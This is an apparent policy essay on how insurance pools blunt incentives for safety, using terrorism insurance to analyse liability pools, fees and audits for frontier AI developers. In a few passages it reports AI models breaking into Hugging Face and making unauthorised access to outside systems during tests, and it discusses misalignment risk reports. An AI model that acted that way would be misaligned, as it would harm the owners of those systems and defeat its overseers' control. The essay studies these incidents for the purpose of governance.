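Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10bn loss, and a safety programme costing $30m a year would halve that chance. The programme would cut the expected loss from $100m a year to $50m, saving more than it costs, so a company that had to pay for the whole loss would buy it.

Now suppose the company pays only the first $500m and a pool pays the other $9.5bn. The programme saves the company 0.5% of $500m, or $2.5m a year, so it won't spend the $30m.

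The pool can restore the incentive by charging a lower premium to a company that buys the programme. The programme saves the pool $47.5m a year in expected claims. If the pool lowers the company's premium by that amount, the company saves $50m a year in total and buys the programme. If the premium is flat, the company saves only $2.5m. Any reduction above $27.5m would be enough, but a small discount for good behaviour would not, since 10% off a $95m premium, for example, would be worth only $9.5m.

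The pool could instead make the company bear more of the loss. With a flat premium, the programme would pay for itself only if the company bore the first $6bn, and few companies could pay that much.

### Companies that couldn't pay anyway

The judgment-proof problem creates the same gap without any pool. If the company has $2bn of assets and no insurance, the $30m programme saves its owners only 0.5% of $2bn, or $10m a year, so they won't buy it. The table gives the yearly saving for this company and for a richer one.

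| Company's assets | No insurance | Pool pays above $500m, flat premium | Pool pays above $500m, premium follows the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $10m | $2.5m | $50m |
| $8bn | $40m | $2.5m | $50m |

A flat-premium pool makes matters worse in the case of the richer company, which would have bought the programme if it had no insurance. The poorer company wouldn't buy the programme either way, and the pool would at least compensate its victims. But the pool would still discourage the poorer company from taking cheaper measures. If the programme cost $5m instead of $30m, that company would buy it without insurance but not with flat-premium cover.

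A premium that follows the risk gives both companies a stronger incentive to prevent losses than having no insurance, because it charges their owners for harm they would otherwise never pay for. That also means the law would have to make the poorer company buy cover. Its owners' expected loss without insurance is $20m a year, and the pool would charge them $95m, so they wouldn't join voluntarily.

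Insurance doesn't remove all of a company's reasons to be careful. An attack or accident may still kill employees, drive away customers and end managers' careers, so a flat premium weakens the incentive to prevent losses but doesn't eliminate it.

Premiums can also affect how much of a risky activity a company undertakes, which Trout and colleagues distinguish from how carefully the company does it. An AI developer could reduce its risk by testing each model more thoroughly or by releasing fewer models. After the September 11 attacks, the US government insured airlines against claims from terrorism and charged them according to how much they flew. This formula did not reward airlines for better security. The charges were also so low that the insurance fund would have needed about 15 years without a claim to collect $1bn, according to Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness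 of Terrorism Risk Financing Solutions* (2007). The government's exposure in 2003 was $113bn.

### What TRIP rewards

Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther write that TRIP gives no incentive to reduce risk, because Congress concentrated on how insurers and the government would share losses. This is slightly too strong, since insurers keep part of each loss and can charge safer customers less for covering that part.

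Suppose the $10bn loss comes from a terrorist attack on the company. Its insurers cover $9.5bn and together earn $5bn a year in premiums from the lines TRIP covers. They would pay their $1bn of deductibles and 20% of the remaining $8.5bn, or $2.7bn in total. The safety programme would save them $13.5m a year. Even if they passed all of this on, the company would save only $16m a year, including the reduction in its expected uninsured losses. That is about half the programme's cost. The programme would also save the government $34m a year in expected payments, but the government charges no premium that it could reduce in return.

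Recoupment hardly changes the company's choice, because everyone in the market shares the cost. After this attack the Treasury would have to collect about $9.5bn, or 2.9% of one year's premiums in the covered lines. If the company pays $20m a year for its insurance, its share would be about $580,000. Halving a 1% annual chance of owing that amount would save the company an expected $2,900 a year.

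TRIP weakens the incentive most when a large loss falls on a few insurers. If the same loss were spread evenly across the market, it would stay within insurers' deductibles, and they would have reason to reward the company for the full $47.5m reduction in their expected claims.

### What customers pay in practice

The terrorism premiums that large companies pay are too small for a discount to pay for much security. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther report that, in 2015, companies with more than $1bn of insured property paid a median of $15 a year for each $1m of property. At that rate, a company with $2bn of property would have paid about $30,000 a year. If it had halved its risk and its insurer had passed on the full benefit, it would have saved $15,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for one full-time guard. Where insurers include terrorism cover at no charge, companies have no premium to reduce.

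Low premiums don't prove that companies spend too little on security. If the expected loss is around $30,000 a year, hiring a guard only to prevent terrorism would be a waste. Low premiums are a problem only if they are well below the expected loss, which is hard to establish because no one is sure how often attacks happen.

Prices seem to vary less between places than the risk does. Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2010), in *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, studied 1,808 large American companies and found that terrorism insurance cost about twice as much in the New York area as elsewhere. RMS attributed 41% of the country's average terrorism loss to New York. If New York had a tenth of the country's insured property, its risk per dollar of property would be about six times that of the rest of the country.

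State regulators are one reason for the narrow range. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan recount that ISO, whose figures many insurers use to set prices, proposed a charge for expected terrorism losses in late 2002. The charge was about $0.10 per $100 of property value in the riskiest parts of Chicago, New York, San Francisco and Washington. Some regulators objected that the higher premiums would drive businesses away, and after negotiations the highest charge ISO filed was $0.03.

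### Pool Re's tariff and its security work

Pool Re has more reason than TRIP to reward prevention, because it pays claims from its own fund. But an owner can get a lower zone rate only by moving. Pool Re offers a separate discount for security, though figures on how many British owners have earned it, or how much it saved them, are hard to find.

Pool Re now reinsures each member's whole terrorism business under one contract, so whether a building owner pays a lower premium after installing barriers probably depends on the owner's insurer. An insurer with thousands of terrorism policies may not find it worth inspecting each building, especially where the premium is a few hundred pounds.

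Pool Re also tries to reduce losses directly. In *Pool Re*, published by the newspaper City AM, chief executive Tom Clementi says the pool sends specialists to prominent venues to assess their weaknesses and estimate what an attack could cost them. He adds that it has helped pay for police defences against drones. It has also committed more than £200m to a government-backed fund that invests in defence and security companies. Clementi gives no estimate of how many attacks or how much damage this has prevented.

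Unlike a premium discount, spending on police also protects businesses that haven't bought terrorism cover. Only 4% of small businesses in Britain have this cover, according to *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes* (Schernberg, 2026). Pool Re's prices can therefore do little to change how careful the other 96% are.

### Insurers may take more risk too

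TRIP may also make insurers less careful about how much cover they sell in one place. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan showed how a large insurer could use TRIP's rules to take on more risk than it would ever have to pay for.

They assumed that an insurer won't risk losing more than 10% of its surplus, the capital it holds beyond what it expects to pay, in one attack. Consider an insurer with a surplus of $20bn and a TRIP deductible of $1bn. Without TRIP, it would limit the cover it sells around a likely target to $2bn. With TRIP's present terms, it can sell x, where

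$1bn + 0.2 × (x − $1bn) = $2bn,

which gives x = $6bn. It collects premiums on three times as much cover and still loses only $2bn in the worst case. This works only for an insurer whose deductible is less than 10% of its surplus, typically one with a lot of business in lines that TRIP doesn't cover, such as home insurance.

Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan then simulated a $25bn attack on New York under the 2005 rules. They compared a case in which half of property owners had terrorism cover with one in which TRIP was permanent, insurers exploited the rules and every owner was insured.

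| Who pays in the end | Half of property owners insured | Insurers exploit the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $13.3bn | $8.4bn |
| All commercial policyholders, through surcharges | $1.7bn | $6.6bn |
| Taxpayers | $2.5bn | $10bn |
| Uninsured owners | $7.5bn | Nothing |

Insurers pay less even though they cover more of the damage. The comparison makes their strategy look a little worse than it is, because some of the extra public spending goes to owners who would otherwise have been uninsured. The simulation also assumes that only 23 large insurers serve the city.

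By 2007, no insurer had done this. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan attribute this partly to Congress authorising TRIP for only two or three years at a time, which was too short for an insurer to rebuild its business around the rules. An insurer that sold more cover would also face more small losses that fell within its deductible, and more claims for fires and other ordinary accidents. Later renewals have been longer, and the bill now before the House would add seven years. But the deductible has stayed at 20% of premium since 2007, so fewer insurers could profit from this approach than under the lower deductibles of TRIP's early years.

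### The evidence behind the charge of moral hazard

Trout and colleagues call TRIP a "straight subsidy" and say there is evidence that it has created moral hazard. They contrast it with the American nuclear liability scheme, in which the industry collectively pays a large share of the cost of any accident. TRIP does subsidize insurers that have claims, but other policyholders would repay most or all of the money after all but the largest attacks.

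*The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011) uses data on hundreds of companies' policies to compare how widely insurers spread their risks in terrorism insurance and in ordinary property insurance, which has no federal guarantee. Insurers were much less diversified in terrorism insurance, which the paper calls "tentative evidence" of moral hazard. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky's 2010 study with Kunreuther reached a similar conclusion.

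Insurers doing a milder version of what Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan had described would produce this pattern, but so could customers' choices. In 2015, 72% of the broker Marsh's clients in the Northeast bought terrorism cover for their property, compared with 54% in the South, according to Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther. An insurer that sold property insurance evenly across the country would therefore end up with its terrorism cover concentrated in the Northeast, even if it were as cautious as before. Comparing the same insurers before and after TRIP began would be more convincing, but they hardly treated terrorism as a separate risk before 2001.

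Michel-Kerjan and Raschky studied insurers' portfolios, not whether businesses with terrorism cover hired fewer guards or installed fewer barriers. Nobody seems to have measured how TRIP or Pool Re affects what policyholders spend on security. That would be difficult because companies don't usually report this spending, and much of it has several purposes, such as deterring thieves as well as bombers.

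Flood insurance provides better evidence. Schernberg compared 14 public-private insurance programmes and reports that subsidised federal flood insurance in the United States encouraged people to move to high-risk areas. Governments may also do less to prevent losses. Critics of Flood Re, the British flood pool, say it allows the government to postpone flood defences. Schernberg recommends that such programmes charge according to risk by default and help people who can't afford the premium through separate, visible subsidies. The American flood programme faced a political backlash when it tried to bring prices closer to risk.

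A terrorism pool probably does less to weaken the incentive to prevent losses than flood insurance does. The price of flood insurance can affect where someone buys a house, whereas a $30,000 terrorism premium is a minor cost for a company with $2bn of property. For AI, the effect depends on whether the premium is large enough to influence a developer's decisions. If a developer's expected liability is $100m a year, a flat premium would remove a much larger incentive than TRIP does.

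### When protection only moves the attack

The discussion so far assumes that prevention is good for everyone, but with terrorism it may not be. *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2002) gives this as the main reason for a government to subsidise terrorism insurance.

As in Major's game, the terrorists in their model move away from protected buildings. They divide a fixed budget among many targets and do best when one more dollar would achieve the same at every target. When an owner hires guards, a dollar spent attacking that building achieves less, so the terrorists spend more on other targets. This lowers the owner's risk and raises everyone else's.

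In the earlier example, the $30m programme prevented $50m of expected losses at one company. If 80% of those losses moved to other companies, the programme would prevent only $10m overall. The company would still gain by paying for it, but the public would be $20m worse off. Lakdawalla and Zanjani conclude that owners should ideally treat terrorism as though it were an earthquake, ignoring any benefit from sending attackers elsewhere.

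A government could tax excessive protection against terrorism, but it would struggle to identify it because protective measures can have other purposes. Dogs that sniff out bombs also find drugs, and a company may leave a city centre for many reasons. Lakdawalla and Zanjani suggest subsidising insurance instead. The subsidy would deliberately use moral hazard, since owners with cheaper insurance buy more of it and spend less on protection.

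They show that, under their assumptions, some subsidy is always better than none. A subsidy of φ per dollar of cover leads people to buy insurance that is worth slightly less to them than it costs, and this waste grows roughly in proportion to φ². The benefit from fewer diverted attacks grows roughly in proportion to φ, so it exceeds the waste when the subsidy is small enough. This result doesn't determine how large the subsidy should be.

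The form of the subsidy also affects the incentive to prevent losses. Suppose better security would lower a company's premium from $100,000 to $80,000. If the government pays a fixed $50,000 towards the premium, the company keeps the whole $20,000 saving. If the government pays half the premium, the company keeps only $10,000. TRIP is closer to the second arrangement, because above the deductible the government pays a fixed percentage of each claim.

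The argument for a subsidy depends on attackers being able to see the protection. Lakdawalla and Zanjani contrast guards and fences with Lojack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars. Because thieves can't tell which cars have it, Lojack discourages car theft generally, according to research they cite. Owners who install it protect other people's cars too, but have no reason to count that benefit, so they buy too little of it. Subsidising their theft insurance would lead them to buy even less.

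Their case for TRIP is theoretical. They published it two months before Congress created TRIP and didn't measure how far security spending merely diverts attacks to other targets. The regulators who rejected high charges in city centres similarly worried that moving offices out of Manhattan might only send terrorists elsewhere.

### When one weak member endangers everyone

Interdependent security is the opposite problem. Kunreuther developed the idea with the economist Geoffrey Heal, and Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan illustrate it with the September 11 attacks. The hijackers got through security at Boston's Logan airport, where staff followed federal rules that didn't provide for the threat. The owner and tenants of the World Trade Center could not have stopped the planes on their own.

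A simple game shows why this discourages prevention. Two firms have connected systems, and a failure at either one costs both of them $1bn. Each firm has a 20% yearly chance of failing unless it spends $180m on protection, which removes its own risk completely. A second failure in the same year does no further damage. (The figures are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| | Other firm protects itself | Other firm doesn't |
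|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to a firm that protects itself | $180m | $380m |
| Yearly cost to a firm that doesn't | $200m | $360m |

A firm saves $20m by protecting itself if the other firm does the same, but loses $20m if the other firm doesn't, because the other firm's failure has a good chance of causing the damage anyway. Both firms may therefore stay unprotected at a cost of $360m each, although both would prefer to be protected at $180m each.

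An insurer that covers both firms can solve this by offering cover only if both protect themselves. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan note that only a monopoly insurer would count all these effects when setting its premiums. With many competing insurers, each would save only on claims from its own customers. A pool that reinsures nearly the whole market, as Pool Re does, can account for these effects better than any private insurer. TRIP covers the whole American market, but it charges no premium and sets no security conditions.

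### Which case fits AI developers?

When the risk is a malfunction, a developer that fixes a dangerous error in its model protects its customers and the people they serve without making any other model more likely to fail. For this risk, a flat premium would simply lead to too little testing.

The risk from an AI system that acts outside human control is closer to a problem of interdependent security. In July 2026, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated the models it was testing, much as the tenants of the World Trade Center had no say in security at Logan Airport, although Hugging Face could at least detect the intrusion and limit the damage. If a runaway system could cause a disaster for everyone, a developer that expects a careless rival to cause it anyway has less reason to be careful, like the firms in the game. Developers would tend to spend too little on safety even without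 a pool, and a pool that charged them all the same premium would make this worse.

Blocking misuse of one developer's model may or may not reduce total harm, because the person blocked may turn to a less guarded model. In the $30m example, suppose the expected loss comes entirely from misuse of the company's model, and the programme blocks half of the misuse that would otherwise succeed.

| What the blocked people do | Fall in the yearly chance of a $10bn loss | Saving to the public |
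|---|---|---|
| All of them give up | 0.5 percentage points | $50m |
| 60% switch to a model that succeeds half as often | 0.35 percentage points | $35m |
| 80% switch to a model that succeeds as often | 0.1 percentage points | $10m |

The programme is worth its cost in the first two cases but not in the third, where Lakdawalla and Zanjani's argument applies. The third case is most likely for abilities that many models already have. For the newest abilities, the alternative model will often be less capable. The best open models were still some months behind closed ones at cyberattacks in mid-2026, so a safeguard on a leading model could at least delay an attack while software companies fix the flaws it would have used.

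Some safeguards work more like Lojack, the hidden car tracker. If several developers secretly monitor accounts for signs of an attack, a criminal who can't tell which ones has to be wary of all of them. Each developer's monitoring then also protects its rivals, though it doesn't deter a criminal who runs an open model at home.

Insurance can also affect attackers. Trout and colleagues mention research suggesting that ransomware insurance has made ransomware more profitable, presumably because insured victims can afford to pay. A pool that reimbursed ransoms could encourage more AI-assisted extortion, even if every policyholder stayed as careful as before.

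Even where safeguards only divert misuse, subsidising AI insurance would be a clumsy response. Lakdawalla and Zanjani proposed subsidies because a government can't supervise all the ways businesses protect themselves from terrorists. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, so a government could tell them directly which safeguards to use. Trout and colleagues point out that a government could demand security measures, disclosure or premiums in exchange for a guarantee.

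Under liability alone, a developer can save as much by diverting misuse to a rival's model as by preventing it. Lakdawalla and Talley (2005), in *Optimal Liability for Terrorism*, ask how civil liability should encourage precautions when courts can't reach the terrorists themselves. If courts made AI developers pay for all harm from the misuse of their models, the company in the example would save $50m in every row of the table, so it would buy the programme even when most of the harm moved to a rival's model.

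A pool that covered both developers would still pay the claims that moved from one to the other, and would save only on those that disappeared. In the third case its expected claims would fall by only about $10m a year, so it would have no reason to offer the company a larger discount. In the first case it could offer nearly $50m. To set these discounts correctly, the pool would have to know where blocked users went and cover the developers of the models they switched to, but developers of open models might not be members.

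## How an AI pool could charge for risk

A pool can reward safety only if it can tell a careful developer from a careless one. It could base each developer's contribution on size, tests and audits, or expert judgement, or it could wait for an accident and then divide the bill among developers. The table applies these methods to the earlier $30m safety programme, which prevents $50m of expected losses a year. It assumes five similar developers and a pool that pays for the whole loss.

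| Basis of the contribution | What the pool must observe | What the programme saves the developer each year |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee or share of revenue | Membership or sales | Nothing |
| Tests, audits and safeguards | The developer's models and controls | Up to $50m, if the tests pick up the improvement |
| Experts' estimates | What experts believe | $10m if they rate the industry as a whole, up to $50m if they rate each developer |
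| Equal charges after an accident | The size of the loss | $10m |

Only tests or expert estimates could save the developer more than the programme costs.

### Fees by size and bills after an accident

Flat fees and revenue shares are cheap to collect and hard to dispute. The US government used to promise to pay nuclear operators' liabilities in return for a fee proportional to each plant's maximum power output. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) points out that this fee could influence only how large a plant the operator chose to build. A share of revenue would also miss some of the risk. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell, so it would have added nothing to the company's contribution.

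*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) defends crude prices on other grounds. Even a premium that ignores safeguards could slow down an industry that is racing too fast, because developers that do more would pay more. This would work only if the premium were large. A charge of 1% of sales would hardly slow a company whose sales are growing quickly.

Charges after an accident need no forecast. They also give each developer a stake in its rivals' behaviour, which is one of their main attractions according to a post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025). In the example, the programme saves each of the five developers $10m a year, so all of them would gain by paying $6m each towards it. But each would gain more if only the other four paid, so they would need a way to make and enforce agreements.

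Developers may also be unable to pay when the bill comes. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to act earlier by awarding punitive damages after near misses. If an accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100bn of harm, for example, the developer would owe an extra $100m. Trout objects that such damages might be unconstitutional and that courts would estimate the odds inconsistently. Developers might then prefer to spend money on lawyers rather than on safety.

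### A compulsory government indemnity

Trout's alternative is for the government to indemnify AI developers directly, with no insurers in between, and to charge them according to risk. The law would make developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes. Anyone training a model above a set amount of effective compute would have to join. (Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for how efficient the training methods are.)

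The scheme would work as follows.

1. A government agency describes possible disasters and estimates the harm from each.
2. About once a year, it asks experts how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to cause each disaster within a given time. The experts include the developers themselves.
3. It uses the answers to set a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
4. Developers pay a fee for each training run. A developer that skipped the last survey may not train a new frontier model until the next one.

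If experts put the chance of a $100bn disaster at 1 in 1,000 per training run, the natural fee would be $100m per run. No government could compensate for human extinction, so a fee for that risk would only be a tax on dangerous activity.

Trout argues that the survey would cost less than government inspections and reveal less, because a developer could report that a new model was dangerous without explaining how it worked.

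However, the proposal's sample question depends only on compute, so two developers that used the same amount of compute to train their models would pay the same fee even if one had much better safeguards. Each would gain only a fifth of the benefit of its own improvements, as in the table. To reward an individual developer, the agency would have to ask about that developer's models, but most outside experts would know little about them.

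### Paying for honest answers

Nobody will find out for decades whether 1 in 1,000 was right, so the agency can't pay experts for accuracy. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of the others will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer k scores

ln(xₖ / gₖ) + Σ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ), summed over all the answers j.

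Here xⱼ is the share of respondents who chose answer j, gⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, and yⱼ is this respondent's own prediction. The left-hand term is positive if the chosen answer is more common than people predicted. The sum penalizes bad predictions and is zero for a perfect one.

Suppose 100 experts say whether the chance of a disaster is at least 1 in 1,000 ("high") or less ("low"). The numbers are invented.

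| | Answered "high" | Answered "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 40 | 60 |
| Their prediction of the share answering "high" | 35% | 20% |
| Score for the answer | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.46 | −0.31 |

The geometric mean of the predictions for "high" is 25%, but 40% of the experts chose it, so "high" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. At $10,000 a point, each expert who answered "high" would gain about $4,600. Each of the others would lose about $3,100, which the agency could deduct from a fixed payment for taking part.

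The rule encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is low expects 80% of the others to agree and expects those who disagree to underestimate that share. If the expert is right, "low" will score about 0.04 and "high" about −0.11. An expert who believes the risk is high expects "high" to score about 0.36 and "low" about −0.14. Both experts therefore expect to score higher by answering honestly, but only if they expect most of the others to be honest too.

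### Respondents with something to gain

A developer that pays the fee has a reason to understate the risk. Suppose the fee depends on the average estimate of 100 respondents. A developer that believes the chance of a $100bn disaster is 1 in 500 but reports zero lowers its fee by $2m per training run, far more than the few thousand dollars it could lose by getting a worse score. Trout suggests either paying much more for good scores or ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee, so that lying could lower only its rivals' fees.

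Five developers could still agree to lie for one another. If they all held the same belief and reported zero, each would save about $8m per run. This wouldn't ruin the scheme as long as the other 95 respondents were honest, but it is worth preventing. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. Participants also couldn't poll experts shortly before the survey, because the rule depends on predictions based on each respondent's own knowledge.

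An agreement among all the respondents to lie would be far more damaging. If everyone answered "low" and predicted that everyone would, each would score zero. The average score is also zero when everyone answers honestly, so the group would lose nothing by lying.

Independent experts may be hard to find. Some experts own shares in AI companies or hope to work for them, which gives them a reason to prefer low fees. Safety researchers have an interest in high fees, because Trout proposes spending the money on safety research.

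Shared error is a more serious problem than collusion, because the scoring rule rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly, even if those beliefs are wrong. If every expert sincerely believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, the developers pay a tenth of what they should and no expert gets a worse score.

Surveys of AI insiders have already produced weak evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether AI could automate research. That part relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the company's models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found such answers poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as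 a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence. Trout says that existing studies of the Bayesian Truth Serum are consistent with the theory, but that researchers need to test it more.

### Returning the fees to safety research

Any developer can use the results of published safety research, so each one would prefer that a rival paid for it. Trout would use part of the fees to correct this through quadratic financing. Developers contribute to the projects they like, and the government raises each project's total to

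(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual contributions. If five developers give $1m each, the project receives $25m, of which the government pays $20m. If one developer gives $5m and nobody else contributes, the project receives $5m and the government adds nothing. Broad support therefore attracts much more public money than one company's enthusiasm.

The formula also rewards cheating. A developer could turn $5m into $25m by disguising it as five separate gifts of $1m. With so few contributors, the government could easily check identities, but the developers could also easily agree to support one another's favourite projects.

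Fees spent on research wouldn't be available for victims, so after a disaster the Treasury would have to pay the claims from general funds, as under TRIP, even though developers would have been paying fees for years. Trout also wants the scheme to have an expiry date or to shift more risk to developers over time.

### When insurance makes an industry safer

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that whether insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard depends on how careless firms would be without it and whether insurers can reduce that carelessness. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than the firm's customers. Customers injured by a product can punish the seller by going elsewhere, so insurance has less carelessness to correct.

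| Condition | Does it hold for frontier developers? |
|---|---|
| Firms take too little care without insurance | Probably. They are racing one another and couldn't pay for the worst harms |
| The victims are mostly not customers | Yes for an epidemic or a runaway system, less so for a faulty update |
| The insurer covers most of the industry | Possible with so few firms, but unlikely without a law or an agreement |
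| Liability is clear | Not yet in the United States |
| The insurer can judge and influence safety | Doubtful, because the developers know much more |

Trout adds that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. The developer most willing to press ahead is also likely to underestimate the danger most.

With only a few developers to cover, an insurer could study each one closely, and a single insurer for all of them would benefit from any research they shared. But five policyholders would produce very few claims to learn from, and an insurer that demanded expensive safeguards from one of them would risk losing a fifth of its business. Compulsory cover from a single insurer would remove that risk, because a dissatisfied developer couldn't switch insurers or drop its cover.

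Trout therefore favours a narrow law requiring developers to buy a lot of cover for catastrophes over a broad one requiring a little cover for everything. The law would bar developers from relying on captives, which are insurers they own, because a subsidiary is unlikely to be strict with its owner. Google and Microsoft already use captives.

### A mutual owned by developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual insurer. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. The three writers, who all work for AIUC, complain that most court cases end in settlements written by lawyers, without any expert investigation of what went wrong.

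In the mutual Trout describes, members would pay according to their activity and risk, and no single member would control the board. Insurers are already exempt from much of US federal antitrust law, though the mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse to admit a competitor. If developers didn't form a mutual voluntarily, the government could make cover compulsory and have insurers provide it through a joint company.

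The nuclear industry is the main precedent. Each American reactor operator must contribute money after an accident at any operator's plant. According to Reddy, this is partly why the operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint body of private insurers, also sends its own engineers to inspect plants. A separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers some of the operators' other risks.

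Trout reports that serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%, and he gives insurers much of the credit. But the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the insurers' contribution is hard to isolate. Trout also praises the insurers' early pricing. In the 1970s they expected one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one every 20,000. He considers the insurers' figure roughly right, but that depends on what counts as serious. American plants have run for several thousand reactor-years with one large meltdown, so one every 400 reactor-years was probably too pessimistic for meltdowns alone.

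Mutual inspection would probably be harder for AI developers than for reactor operators. Most reactor operators sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by showing one another their methods. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn how to build a better model. The mutual would probably need to hire its own inspectors and ban them from later working for competitors of the developers they inspected. The developers who owned the mutual would also all want low premiums, particularly if the government paid for the largest losses. They would have less reason to be strict about a disaster that cost far more than the mutual could pay.

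### What cyber insurers did

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are much less hopeful in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They found that cyber insurers competed on price and did little to improve their customers' security, and they expect the same of AI insurers. An insurer that demands expensive precautions loses customers to one that asks only for a completed form.

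Trout accepts part of this. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, to keep them from becoming evidence of negligence. This may have reduced what insurers paid in lawsuits, but it also kept companies from learning how to prevent the next attack. Trout would counter this by requiring disclosure and imposing liability regardless of fault, so that there would be less reason to hide evidence of negligence.

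He replies that cyber insurers have improved recently. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and they broadly agree on a few required controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. Profitability proves that insurers charge enough in total, but not that their customers suffer fewer attacks.

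Developers couldn't leave a compulsory pool for a cheaper insurer, so the pool would avoid the price competition that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. Its managers would still have to learn which precautions work, and they would have far fewer claims to study than cyber insurers have.

### Who should choose the auditor?

Another problem with basing fees on audits is that auditors may be lenient if developers hire them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) criticises plans in which the government licenses private organisations to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to use such organisations, and Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five of them. Developers would typically choose and pay their own auditor under these plans. Weil compares this to the credit-rating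 agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had reason to be lenient because the sellers of risky securities could take their business elsewhere.

Supporters of these plans reply that the government can withdraw the licences of auditors that are too lenient. Weil answers that the government would need expertise to check the auditors' judgments, and that if it had that expertise, it would have much less need for private auditors.

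Supporters also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since 1894 and now takes its fees from manufacturers. Weil gives two reasons why its success may not carry over to AI. Fire insurers, who were paying for fire damage, backed it in its early decades. People who buy a toaster also want a safe one, but many victims of an AI disaster would never have been the developer's customers.

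He would instead require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers hire the auditors. An insurer that accepted a lenient audit would lose its own money. It could also charge more for a model that was hard to evaluate, which would give developers a reason to be open.

Weil concedes that this works only for losses an insurer could pay. If a disaster would bankrupt the insurer anyway, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the most extreme risks. A state-backed pool has the same weakness for losses above the amount it pays from its own funds. But it could avoid the rating agencies' conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and paying them from members' contributions.

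### How much can an outsider see?

Anthropic has given outside evaluators unusually good access, so its case is a favorable test of what a pool could learn. A section of the company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, poses a low risk of catastrophic harm.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed that the risk was low mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. A pool that accepted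 this reasoning should give little discount for the safeguards and expect to charge more as the models improve.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Anthropic worked with a reviewer that criticised it, which is modest evidence against Weil's fear. However, no premium depended on the result, and a developer that volunteers for scrutiny may not be typical.

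METR has since had better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive internal data to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A pool could still use the conclusions, but its other members, who in a mutual would be Anthropic's competitors, couldn't check them.

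Even a developer's own records can be incomplete. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth only in August, while gathering records for METR. The company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in tests that the same partner built and that had the same mistaken connection to the internet, so an insurer shouldn't count them as four independent events.

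Safeguards may also fail without anyone noticing. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. A pool that offered a discount for the filter would have kept giving it for nearly a year while the protection was weaker.

According to the same post, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". A pool can't turn these words into a fee without numbers. If "very low" meant 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" meant 1 in 1,000, the annual fee for a $100bn disaster should have risen from $10m to $100m.

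### What government tests could add

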